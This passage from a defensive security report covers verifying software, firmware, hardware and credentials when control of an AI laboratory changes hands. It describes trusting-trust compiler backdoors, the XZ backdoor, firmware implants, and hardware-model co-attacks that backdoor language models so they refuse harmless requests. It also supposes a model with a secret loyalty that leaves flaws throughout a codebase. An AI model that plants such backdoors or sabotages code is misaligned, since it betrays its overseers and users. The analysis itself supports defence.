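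Thompson's attack passes on a backdoor in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew.
2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this altered source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both changes from the source.

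The login program's source had never changed, and the compiler's source was clean again. But anyone who recompiled the compiler had to use the installed version, which put both changes back into the new compiler. Reading the source would not reveal the attack, because it now existed only in the compiler's executable file, the machine code that a computer runs.

The security researcher David A. Wheeler reports on his web page *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson actually ran this attack on colleagues, though the compiler never left the organisation. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. The colleagues noticed this and eventually broke the self-copying part of the attack, perhaps without realising what it was.

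Criminals have used a simpler version of this attack that doesn't copy itself. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to download a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added malicious code to the apps they built. The security firm FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps carried the code.

### Checking one compiler with another

In his dissertation of the same name, Wheeler (2009) developed a way to detect Thompson's attack, from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer. *Diverse double-compiling* uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. Wheeler's largest demonstration checked version 3.0.4 of GCC, a widely used free compiler, with version 11.0 of icc, a commercial one from Intel. If *c*(*s*, *k*) is the program that compiler *k* produces from source *s*, the steps are:

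stage 1 = *c*(GCC source, icc)

stage 2 = *c*(GCC source, stage 1)

check: is stage 2 identical, bit for bit, to the GCC executable under test?

The stage 1 program is GCC compiled with icc. Its bits differ from those of the GCC executable under test because different compilers translate a large program differently. But both programs should behave as GCC's source specifies, so they should produce the same output when given the same input, which in the second step is GCC's own source. If the executable under test contained Thompson's attack, stage 2 would lack the extra code and would differ from that executable.

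Wheeler eventually got an exact match, but it took a lot of work. The finished program included the name of the folder in which GCC was built, so he had to use the same name each time. GCC's build instructions also reused a library from an earlier step when they should have rebuilt it. Wheeler had first tried to check the GCC supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, but the project hadn't kept enough information to recreate it, so he built a fresh copy and checked that instead. The match therefore shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it is not evidence about the copies that the public was using. In another demonstration, the method exposed a deliberate attack in a small Lisp compiler.

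A match proves that the executable corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it. The proof assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that the second compiler interprets the source correctly. Most importantly, the second compiler and the machine running the check must be free of any attack that affects this particular result. The second compiler can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to plant the same attack in both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attacker has finished.

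A mismatch is harder to interpret. It shows that one of the assumptions has failed, but the cause could be an attack, a bug or a difference in folder names.

A receiving body wouldn't have to do this for every tool. Many compilers are public, so it could download copies the outgoing controller never handled and use them to rebuild anything the laboratory wrote for itself. It couldn't rebuild compilers that chip makers supply without source, but a fresh copy from the maker would remove any changes the outgoing controller had made. The receiving body would then have to trust the maker.

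### Builds that anyone can repeat

Wheeler's comparison works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same bits. A *reproducible build* has this property for a whole program. Many builds aren't reproducible because they record the time or a folder name, or do the work in a different order each time. Developers fix this by removing such details or setting them to agreed values.

Once a build is reproducible, several parties can carry it out on separate machines and compare hashes. This catches tampering on any one of those machines. In an attack that became public in 2020, intruders installed malware on SolarWinds' build system that inserted a backdoor into the company's network-management product during compilation. Wheeler recommends independently verified reproducible builds as a defence against such attacks. But if every party uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get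 the same corrupted program, and their hashes will match.

One way to avoid this is to build the compiler up from a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. Engineers use that program to build a slightly more capable tool, use that tool to build a better one, and continue until they can compile a full compiler and then everything else. GNU Mes, a simple C compiler, is an early step in such a chain for the Guix operating system. In 2023, the Guix project announced that its chain began with a 357-byte program.

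Developers have also applied Wheeler's method to GNU Mes. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got identical results, and later did the same with another compiler, tcc. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that most of the test systems shared many components, so one attack could have affected them all. A chain like this also runs on an existing operating system and on firmware that rebuilding does not change.

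### What would have caught the XZ backdoor

A backdoor found in XZ Utils in 2024 shows that reading source code and rebuilding it can each miss malicious code. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the project's only maintainer and became a second maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that, on some systems, let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service without an account.

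The backdoor came in two parts. The malicious code was in the project's public *repository*, the shared store of its source, disguised as compressed test files. Such files often look like noise, and some are corrupt on purpose. Jia Tan left the instructions that extracted the code and added it to the program out of the repository, and put them in the *release archive*, the package that Linux distributors download and build.

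| Check | Would it have exposed the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Reading the code in the repository | Probably not, because the extracting instructions were missing and the rest looked like test data |
| Reading everything in the release archive | Possibly, but the instructions were in a long build script that few people read |
| Rebuilding from the release archive | No, because every honest builder would get the same backdoored program |
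| Rebuilding from the repository and comparing the results | Yes, because that version would lack the backdoor |
| Diverse double-compiling | No, because there was nothing wrong with the compiler |

None of these checks caught the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after he noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. He announced the discovery on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached most widely used versions of Linux.

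A receiving body should therefore rebuild from the material that programmers edited, and treat scripts and test files as part of the program. It can't count on a delay like the one Freund noticed, because an outgoing controller would know how fast its system normally runs and could supply the only figures for comparison.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

The British government spent more than a decade trying to check the software in telephone and internet equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer it didn't fully trust. In 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014, an Oversight Board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, reported on the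 centre each year.

The centre could read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran programs that Huawei had compiled in China. The staff needed to show that those programs came from the source they had read. The board's 2016 report said that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The 2017 report reached the same overall conclusion, although two problems had come to light by then.

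According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. When Huawei delivered all of it again in 2017, every new package contained more code than before. Huawei also couldn't build its own products repeatably. After much work on four pilot products, Huawei and the centre achieved a repeatable build for one. The board lowered its conclusion to "only limited assurance".

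The *Annual Report 2019* was more critical. No British network had been able to use the repeatable version of the first product, because it depended on versions of other software that the networks didn't have. The centre hadn't finished checking the other three products. The report attributed the problems to a disorderly build process, in which machines started work with leftovers from earlier builds and some compilers gave different output each time. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, concluded that redesigning the whole process would be better than continuing to try to match individual products. The board again offered only limited assurance.

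By the time of the 2020 report, the centre had matched eight product builds to their source. But each match still took a special project rather than coming from Huawei's normal process, so the NCSC doubted that the progress would last, and the board's conclusion stayed the same. The *Annual Report 2021* recorded more progress on matching but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020. By then, according to IT World Canada, the government had decided to stop network operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020.

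The centre took about seven years to get its first repeatable build, even with Huawei's cooperation. The British networks had to run what Huawei shipped, so the match was essential. A receiving body has the advantage that it can run the programs it has built itself and delete the delivered ones. It should still try to match them, because a mismatch may be a sign of tampering or of missing source code, as in Huawei's first deliveries. But if the laboratory's build process is as disorderly as Huawei's, a mismatch will reveal very little.

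### Flaws that could be mistakes

The centre did find many problems in the source code. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts network traffic, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

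Some of the code was also misleading. Copying data in the C language is dangerous if the program doesn't check that the destination has enough room, so Huawei's rules required functions that make this check. The centre found functions with "safe" in their names that accepted the size of the destination, ignored it and called the unsafe version. The board suspected some developers of hiding bad practice to avoid fixing it. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state was behind the defects, but it warned a range of attackers could exploit them.

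Someone who wanted to keep access could leave this kind of flaw. In XZ, besides the main backdoor, Jia Tan put a stray full stop into a small test program that checks during a build whether the computer supports a certain security feature. The full stop made the test fail every time, so builds that used the test left the feature out. Anyone who found the full stop but not the backdoor would have taken it for a typing error.

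No check on compilers or builds can detect a flaw like this, because the finished program matches its source code. Reviewers can find the flaw but, as with a model's favouritism, often can't tell whether it is deliberate. The receiving body should fix it either way, but intent affects how far the body should trust everything else from the same source.

In a modern laboratory, a model may have written a suspicious line of code. Pistillo and colleagues say that models write more than 90% of new code at Anthropic, which suggests that most of the code in a transfer could come from models that the outgoing controller trained. If one of those models had a secret loyalty, it could have left flaws throughout the codebase that would remain after the receiving body replaced it. This resembles Thompson's attack, especially if the model also wrote the training code for its successor. Unlike Thompson's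 backdoor, which left no trace in the compiler's source, the model's flaws would be in the source code, where a reviewer could find them.

Models can now review the code as well. AI systems became much better at finding software flaws during 2026, and a receiving body could have them read an entire codebase repeatedly, which no human team could do. It should use models from several suppliers, for the same reason that Wheeler used a second compiler. The delivered model might overlook flaws that it or a related model had written.

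However, an outgoing controller can use the same tools to screen what it plants. If it has kept a copy of the source, it can also use them after the transfer to search for ordinary mistakes, then exploit those to get back in without having planted anything. The receiving body therefore has to fix flaws quickly as well as find them. It can reduce this work by leaving out code it doesn't need, since running a finished model takes much less software than training a new one. Replacing old code also makes the outgoing controller's copy a less accurate guide to the system in use.

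## Implants in firmware and hardware

A receiving body that rebuilds its software from clean source code still runs that software on the machines it took over. A server in an AI data centre contains several smaller computers, each with its own processor and firmware. Altered firmware on one of these computers is a *firmware implant*, and altered circuitry in a chip is a *hardware trojan*.

### Where firmware sits

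The small computer with the widest reach is usually the *baseboard management controller*, which lets administrators manage a server remotely. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) describes it as a separate machine attached to the server, with its own memory, storage, operating system and accounts. It runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off. Anyone who logs in to it can control the server's keyboard and power, and choose what the server boots from. Some controllers can also read and write part of the server's memory without the server's operating system detecting it. According to the NSA (2023), attackers can use these controllers to disable the features that protect start-up and to spread implants across a network.

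| Position | Ordinary job | What an implant there could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Remote administration | Screen, keyboard, power, attached drives and sometimes memory |
| Boot firmware | Starting the server and loading its operating system | Potentially anything the server does, because it runs first |
| Accelerator | The model's arithmetic | Weights, users' requests and the model's answers |
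| Network card | Traffic in and out | Unencrypted traffic, and on some servers parts of main memory |
| Drive | Storing files | Any unencrypted file, including what the server gets when it reads one |

Firmware implants can survive a thorough clean-up because wiping a disk erases only the area that holds files. A drive stores its firmware outside that area. A server's management controller stores its firmware on a separate memory chip, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drive doesn't affect it.

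Firmware also has ordinary flaws that an outgoing controller could exploit. Moore used language models to analyze 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and ended with 123 confirmed findings. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the disclosed flaws affected controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and Huawei, among others. Harper (2026) reported in October that an exploit for a flaw in servers' boot firmware was in circulation (*Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*).

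Isolating the management controllers would help against outsiders who exploit such flaws, but unplugging the management cable is not enough to isolate them. On some servers the controller shares the main network port, and Moore notes that an administrator can switch the controller to that port with a command.

### Implants that attackers have used

The best-documented drive implant belonged to the Equation Group, a hacking group that the Russian security firm Kaspersky exposed in 2015. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes two versions, apparently from 2010 and 2013, of a module that rewrote hard-drive firmware. The later version could alter 12 categories of drive from most of the large manufacturers. The rewritten firmware survived disk formatting and operating system reinstallation, and it kept a hidden storage area on the drive.

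The group rarely used this module in real attacks. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group worldwide and found the module in only a few cases. The software identified drives by serial number, so the attackers could alter one drive without touching others. In a second article, *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there*, Kaspersky predicted that the technique would remain very rare. The group seems to have saved the module for its most valuable targets, so its rarity is much less reassuring for a body that holds a frontier model than for most computer owners.

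Attackers have also used implants in management controllers. In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported one called iLOBleed in HP servers. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says that attackers had used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations, and Security Affairs dates the attacks from 2020. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the implant blocked the update but reported that it had succeeded. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains that the implant could be detected because the login page displayed the new version number but still had the old version's design, which a more careful attacker would have updated too.

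HP had fixed a serious flaw in these controllers in 2017. But in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit*, a 2022 thread on HP's support forum, someone from Amnpardaz wrote that their firm had seen attacks affect the firmware of fully patched servers. Updating a server also doesn't show that it was clean beforehand.

### Trojans that researchers have built

The evidence for hardware trojans comes mostly from laboratories. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, showed that a chip factory could add a backdoor as small as a single logic gate to a processor. The added circuit collects a little electric charge each time an unlikely event occurs, and acts only once enough has built up. The team had real chips made to demonstrate the attack, and it worked on them. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the idea of hardware trojans aimed at neural networks.

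Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, put a trojan into a commercial machine-learning accelerator design running on a reprogrammable chip. The trojan replaced 30 of a model's weights as they entered the accelerator. The model then classified stop signs with a small trigger pattern as right-of-way signs in about 78% of cases. The added circuitry enlarged the accelerator by 0.24% and did not slow it down. The stored model never changed, so its hash would still have matched.

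In this design, someone has to load the replacement weights into the trojan after the chip is made, because the chip's makers don't know which model it will run. If the receiving body switched to a different model, the trojan would stay dormant until someone reprogrammed it. Warnecke and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order in which weights enter the accelerator, so that the trojan can't identify the ones it is meant to replace.

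Two later studies split the backdoor between the model and the chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) did this for image classifiers, and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. In the language-model attack, slightly edited weights produce a faint internal signal when the trigger appears. The altered chip detects the signal and briefly changes a few internal values, which activates a response that the attacker has hidden in the weights.

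On trusted hardware, the edited Qwen2.5-3B model refused 3.3% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, about the same as the clean model. With the trojan active, it refused 99.9%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, described earlier, did not recover the trigger in any test, because the weights contained only part of the backdoor. After further training meant to remove backdoors, the backdoor still worked in 96% of cases. In another variant, the trigger was a word that the model wrote itself, so nothing in the user's request would have looked suspicious.

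As with the compilation backdoor described earlier, testing the weights in a different setup could miss this backdoor. The receiving body would do better to send the same requests to its own trusted machines and to the delivered ones, and compare the answers. This would expose the backdoor only if one of the requests led to the trigger. Small differences in arithmetic between chips can also change an answer when there is no backdoor.

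These attacks are demonstrations too. They target custom chips, mostly for small devices, and *HAMLOCK* excludes commercial graphics processors. It says there have been no widespread reports of attacks on deep-learning accelerators, but it cites documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips. Public evidence of real attacks may be scarce partly because almost nobody looks inside chips.

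Most laboratories buy accelerators that one company designed and another manufactured. The outgoing controller of such a laboratory could alter firmware on its own premises but would need help from the designer or the factory to plant a trojan in the silicon, so I expect firmware implants to be more common. A controller whose laboratory designs its own accelerators is much better placed to plant a hardware trojan. The 2026 attack requires someone who can change both the model and the chip, which such a laboratory can normally do and an outside supplier usually can't.

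### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is the clearest historical case of a company selling equipment with hidden access. More than 120 governments bought its products to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. The BND left in about 1993, and the CIA owned it until about 2018. Some machines had been deliberately weak since the 1950s, under an understanding between US intelligence and the company's founder, Boris Hagelin. At the operation's peak, Crypto AG's machines accounted for at least 40% of the NSA's machine decryption output.

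Several customers became suspicious. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina confronted Crypto AG about its machines. A company expert replied that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but the main product was secure, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Bühler couldn't reveal who owned the company because he didn't know.

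Technical checks did not reveal the weakness because it was in the design itself. A rigged machine's output passed the usual statistical tests for randomness, but it contained patterns that the NSA knew how to exploit. A customer who compared a machine with its drawings, or with another machine of the same model, would have found no difference. The designers also wanted any flaw that was discovered to look like a mistake. A few of the company's engineers noticed weaknesses, but managers who knew the secret overruled them or pushed them out.

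The Soviet Union and China avoided the flaw without having to find it, because they distrusted the company's Western connections and never bought its machines. A receiving body can no longer refuse the equipment, but it can still choose which tasks to run on it.

### Reading, comparing and rewriting firmware

iLOBleed shows why a body shouldn't ask a device which firmware it has. An engineer can instead switch off the server, attach a separate reader to the memory chip and copy its contents. The team behind *PMFault* (2023) did this with a server's management controller and found that the firmware was neither encrypted nor signed. Reading is harder when the firmware is encrypted or sits inside the processor, where an outside reader can't reach it. A copy of the stored firmware also won't reveal malicious code that exists only in working memory.

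The copy is useful only if the receiving body has something to compare it with. If the source is available and the build is reproducible, the receiving body can build its own image and look for differences. Much firmware is proprietary, and in that case the next best reference is a copy from the device's maker or from an identical device that the outgoing controller never touched. Padvish's *What is iLO?*, a page from iLOBleed's discoverers, offers a tool that compares HP controllers' firmware with known good copies. Even if the copies match, the receiving body still has to trust the maker, as with compilers. Memory chips also hold settings and accounts, which legitimately differ between machines, so someone has to examine those separately.

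Rewriting the firmware can remove an implant that nobody has found. The receiving body should read the old contents first, because overwriting them destroys evidence. It should then write the new image with external equipment, since the device's own update function may falsely report success. It should also rewrite the firmware on all the devices in a server together. The management controller exchanges messages with network cards, power supplies and accelerators, and Moore found that it accepts these messages without checking who sent them. A compromised card could therefore attack a controller that has just been cleaned.

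Rewriting firmware can't change a chip's circuits or code permanently built into it at the factory. Many devices also accept only firmware signed by their maker, so the receiving body may have to use the maker's version.

### Measured boot

After cleaning the machines, the receiving body needs to know that they keep starting with the right firmware. *Measured boot* provides a record. Before each program in the start-up sequence runs, the previous one computes its hash and adds it to a protected register, usually in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. If *r* is the register's current value, *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, then:

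*r*(new) = *H*(*r*(old) ‖ *H*(next program))

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious program that starts late can add to the register but can't work out what to add to restore the approved value. The security chip signs the final value, and another machine compares it with the value the receiving body expects.

The sequence has to start with something trustworthy, because the first program has no predecessor to measure it. A *hardware root of trust* is a component that nobody can alter after manufacture and that performs the first measurement. Measurement only records what ran, but the component may also stop unapproved firmware from running. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) describes one that checks the vendor's signature before letting the boot firmware run.

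*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes Bolted, a design that lets people who rent whole servers inspect open-source firmware and then confirm for themselves that their machines run that version. Bolted does not cover some components, including management controllers, drives, and any graphics processors and network cards that store their own firmware. Newer equipment covers more of these, but the receiving body has to check device by device.

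A correct measurement also doesn't show that the approved firmware is free of flaws, or that nobody took control of it after it started. The mechanism itself can also fail. Supermicro needed three rounds of patches over more than a year to fix the check on its management controllers' firmware (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*). SecurityWeek reports that one of the flaws also let attackers bypass the root of trust. Measured boot can't detect a trojan in the silicon either, because it measures only code.

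### Looking inside chips

Specialists can check a chip for implants by removing its layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on four generations of chip, from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team made small changes to the designs, and another tried to find them in images of the manufactured chips. The results were encouraging, but Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the searchers missed some changes on the 28-nanometre chips. Leading AI accelerators have even finer features.

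The method assumes the original design contains no backdoor, so it would not have detected the weaknesses designed into Crypto AG machines. If the design files are missing or suspect, the inspectors have to reconstruct an unfamiliar circuit and work out whether any of it is malicious. Warnecke and colleagues think even a state with the resources to do this for one chip couldn't do it for many. The inspection also destroys the chip, so the results are evidence only about similar chips.

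Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an inspector can also look inside a chip without removing it from its board. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes how to do this with a modified digital camera. The images show only the larger features, so the chip also needs self-tests to check the finer ones. An inspector could use this method to spot a substituted chip or a large added block of circuitry, but probably not a single extra logic gate.

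### How many boards to inspect

Because close inspection is slow, the receiving body will be tempted to inspect a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the boards carry implants and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one implant is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fraction *f* of boards carry implants, the chance that *n* randomly chosen boards are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 1%, inspecting about 300 boards gives a 95% chance of finding an implant. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

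If only 10 boards out of 20,000 carry implants, the formula gives about 6,000. This is slightly too many, because the formula allows inspectors to pick the same board twice. When they don't, and *k* of the *N* boards carry implants, a better approximation is:

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

This gives about 5,200. Both formulas assume that an inspection always detects an implant. The last column below shows the results if it detects one only half the time.

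| Implants among 20,000 boards | Inspections for a 95% chance, if none is overlooked | If inspectors overlook half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 300 | About 600 |
| 10 | About 5,200 | About 10,400 |
| 1 | 19,000 | Impossible |

If the inspection can't detect the implant at all, no sample is large enough. Destructively imaging 5,200 boards would also use up a quarter of the fleet. Finding one implant doesn't remove the others, and a sample of that size would contain, on average, only two or three of the ten implants.

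### Why replacement is better in critical positions

Sampling works best against an attacker who alters machines indiscriminately. The Equation Group chose individual drives by serial number, and an outgoing controller could be just as selective because it knows which servers hold the keys, connect to outside networks or compute the hashes that others rely on. Ten implants in those servers could be more useful than a thousand in ordinary accelerator boards, and sampling would be much less likely to find them.

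The receiving body can identify most of the same positions. Suppose 100 servers perform these functions. Replacing all 100, along with their drives and network cards, would remove every implant in them, including any that inspection would miss, and would take far less work than inspecting 5,200 boards. The body might also move jobs to different machines, because an implant in a server that used to hold keys is less useful once the keys are elsewhere.

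Replacing parts means trusting the new supplier instead, and someone could intercept the parts on the way. Kaspersky describes how the Equation Group's malware reached participants in a scientific conference on CDs of the proceedings sent by post. Buying from ordinary stock, without revealing which unit will go where, makes it harder to target a particular machine. For the most sensitive jobs, the body could use equipment from two unrelated makers and require their results to agree.

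Replacing 20,000 accelerators would be much more expensive and might take years, so most of them will probably stay. It is still worth sampling them to check for widespread tampering, as well as rewriting their firmware and comparing them with other hardware. The receiving body can also limit what a missed implant could do by keeping the boards away from keys and outside networks, although such an implant could still corrupt the model's answers.

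## Undisclosed accounts, keys and dependence on the supplier's updates

Machines with clean firmware and rebuilt software will still let in anyone who has a valid credential. An outgoing controller that kept one doesn't need an implant, so the receiving body has to replace the accounts and keys too. Even then, if the receiving body keeps taking new versions of the model from the supplier that built it, the supplier can keep changing the system openly and with permission.

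### Credentials that outlast a handover

In a large laboratory, programs probably log in far more often than people do. The programs' credentials are the easiest to overlook, because no employee types them or returns them when leaving.

| Credential | What its holder can do | Why a handover can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | Change settings, read files and create more accounts | Someone may have made a spare for emergencies, or given it a program's name |
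| Service account, used by a program | Anything the program can do, at any hour | Nobody in particular owns it, and changing its password may stop the program |
| Remote-login key | Open a command line on a server without a password | Each server has its own list of accepted keys, often with no expiry date |
| Access token | Use one service, such as a code repository | Engineers copy tokens into scripts and settings files |
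| Cloud root account | Control everything the organisation rents from a cloud provider | Whoever controls its recovery email address may be able to reset it |
| Identity-provider signing key | Log in as anyone | It is a secret inside a server, so it isn't on any list of accounts |
| Software-signing key | Make machines accept a program as genuine | Build machines may hold copies, and some devices trust the key for years |

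The receiving body can look for missing accounts by comparing the laboratory's list with login records. Suppose the laboratory lists 4,000 accounts, the records show 3,000 in use, and 2,940 of those are on the list. The other 60 are undeclared. If listed and unlisted accounts are equally likely to appear in the records, a standard estimate of the total is:

*N* ≈ 4,000 × 3,000 ÷ 2,940 ≈ 4,082

This suggests that about 22 more accounts appear in neither place. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It works for forgotten accounts but not for hidden ones, because someone hiding an account can keep it off the list and also leave it unused until after the handover.

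### The key that issues identities

Changing every password is the obvious precaution, but it fails if the outgoing controller still holds the key that issues identities. Most large organisations use an *identity provider*, a central service that checks a person's password once and then issues a signed token that other systems accept. Let *k* be the provider's secret key, *K* the matching public key, and *c* a statement such as "this is the chief administrator, until six o'clock". Then:

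token = *c* and *s*, where *s* = Sign(*k*, *c*)

a system lets the visitor in if Verify(*K*, *c*, *s*) succeeds

The password doesn't appear in either line because the provider uses it only to decide whether to sign. Someone with a copy of *k* can sign a token without involving the provider, which also avoids the phone code that the provider would normally request. A defender's best chance of noticing is to compare the system's records with the provider's, because the system will have logged a visit for which the provider never issued a token.

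In 2023, a group that Microsoft linked to China used one such key, a Microsoft signing key created in 2016, to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for unusually detailed logs and had written its own alert for odd access to mailboxes.

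Replacing a stolen key can also fail to keep an intruder out. In Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used identity system, one master key protects the tickets that let users in. The system accepts the previous version of that key as well as the current one, so administrators have to change it twice before a stolen copy stops working. If the intruder still has administrator rights, they can copy the new key too.

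### Starting again from an empty directory

The stronger remedy is to build a new identity system that inherits nothing from the old one. The receiving body could do it in this order:

1. Install the identity software on new machines that it controls, from a copy that the outgoing controller never handled. The directory starts empty, with no imported accounts and no link that would let the old system vouch for anyone.
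2. Generate the new master keys in front of witnesses, inside a device designed never to release them.
3. Create accounts for named people, who prove their identity in person and use new laptops. An old laptop might record the new credentials.
4. Take over the cloud root accounts, along with the email addresses, phone numbers and internet domain names that could reset them.
5. Readmit the other systems one at a time. Engineers rebuild each system, delete its old login keys, make it trust only the new provider, and give each of its programs a new account with a stated purpose and an expiry date.
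6. Replace the software-signing keys, and re-encrypt stored files under new keys.
7. Leave some of the old credentials in place as alarms. They look usable but open nothing, and any attempt to use one alerts the staff.

The second step has a well-known precedent. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, holds public ceremonies to manage the key that protects the top of the naming system. At least three of seven outside key holders must take part, and ICANN streams the event. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open.

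A body can protect a backup of its own key by a similar rule. To let any three of seven people recover a secret number *S*, it picks random numbers *a* and *b* and gives person *i* the value *f*(*i*), where:

*f*(*x*) = *S* + *ax* + *bx*²  (with arithmetic modulo a large prime)

Any three values determine the curve and therefore *S*, while two values leave every possible *S* equally likely. No single official can leave with the key, and the body can still recover it if four of the seven people disappear.

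Readmitting systems one at a time is slow, but it can reveal undisclosed access. When a program stops working because its old account is gone, an engineer has to ask what the program was for and who relied on it. If nobody can answer, the program should stay disconnected.

The alarms on old credentials will also go off for innocent reasons at first, because forgotten scripts will keep trying their old passwords. Once those stop, an attempt from outside is strong evidence that somebody kept a credential, and it shows which one. A lack of attempts is much weaker evidence that nobody did. A careful outgoing controller would expect the alarms and might never try the old keys, or might have copied everything it wanted before the credentials were changed, in which case re-encrypting the files would not protect the copies.

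### What three insiders kept

Criminal cases against insiders show some of the ways people keep or use access as they leave. In July 2008, managers at San Francisco's technology department reassigned Terry Childs, the engineer who had built the city's main network, and asked for its passwords. Childs, the only person who had them, refused to give working ones, and police arrested him. The network kept running, but the city could not administer it for 12 days, until Childs gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail.

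The city couldn't just reset the equipment because, according to court records, Childs had disabled password recovery and had kept some devices' settings only in memory that a loss of power would erase. Anyone who tried to force their way in risked losing the network. A jury convicted him in 2010, and he received a four-year sentence. Prosecutors had also charged him over modems that could have let someone in from outside, but a judge dismissed those charges before the trial.

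According to the Justice Department, Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities. One of his programs regularly checked whether his account was still active. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". When the company disabled the account in September 2019, the program locked out thousands of users around the world. Investigators traced the malicious code to Lu's user ID and found that he had searched the internet for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

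In the third case, the retained access was an ordinary account that the employer had not closed. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, worked for a contractor that hosted data for more than 45 US agencies. An indictment that the Justice Department announced in December 2025 alleges that the company dismissed both of them in a remote meeting on 18 February 2025 and cut off Sohaib's access but not Muneeb's. Prosecutors accuse Muneeb of deleting about 96 government databases within roughly an hour and of asking an AI tool how to clear the logs. They used the surviving records to reconstruct the evening almost minute by minute.

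The Akhter case is an argument for cutting off all the old accounts at once. Lu's program went off because the company disabled his account, as any security manual recommends, so his case is an argument for rehearsing the cutoff on an isolated copy of the system first. The alarms in the last step of the rebuild also help a little, because an old account that still counts as active but has no powers would not have set off code like Lu's.

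All three cases were discovered because the harm was obvious. The city couldn't get into its own network, users couldn't log in, and databases were missing. Someone who kept a credential only to read files would have caused no such disruption, and an outgoing controller would mostly want that kind of access. Court records therefore probably understate how often people secretly keep access, and they contain little information on how to detect it.

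### The Pentagon's case against Claude

A supplier can still influence a system through updates after the receiving body changes the keys, because the receiving body accepts those updates itself. The fullest public argument about this influence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used special versions called Claude Gov. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

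The Department's technical case came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also cited Anthropic's conduct, writing that the company had wanted a say in operational decisions and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

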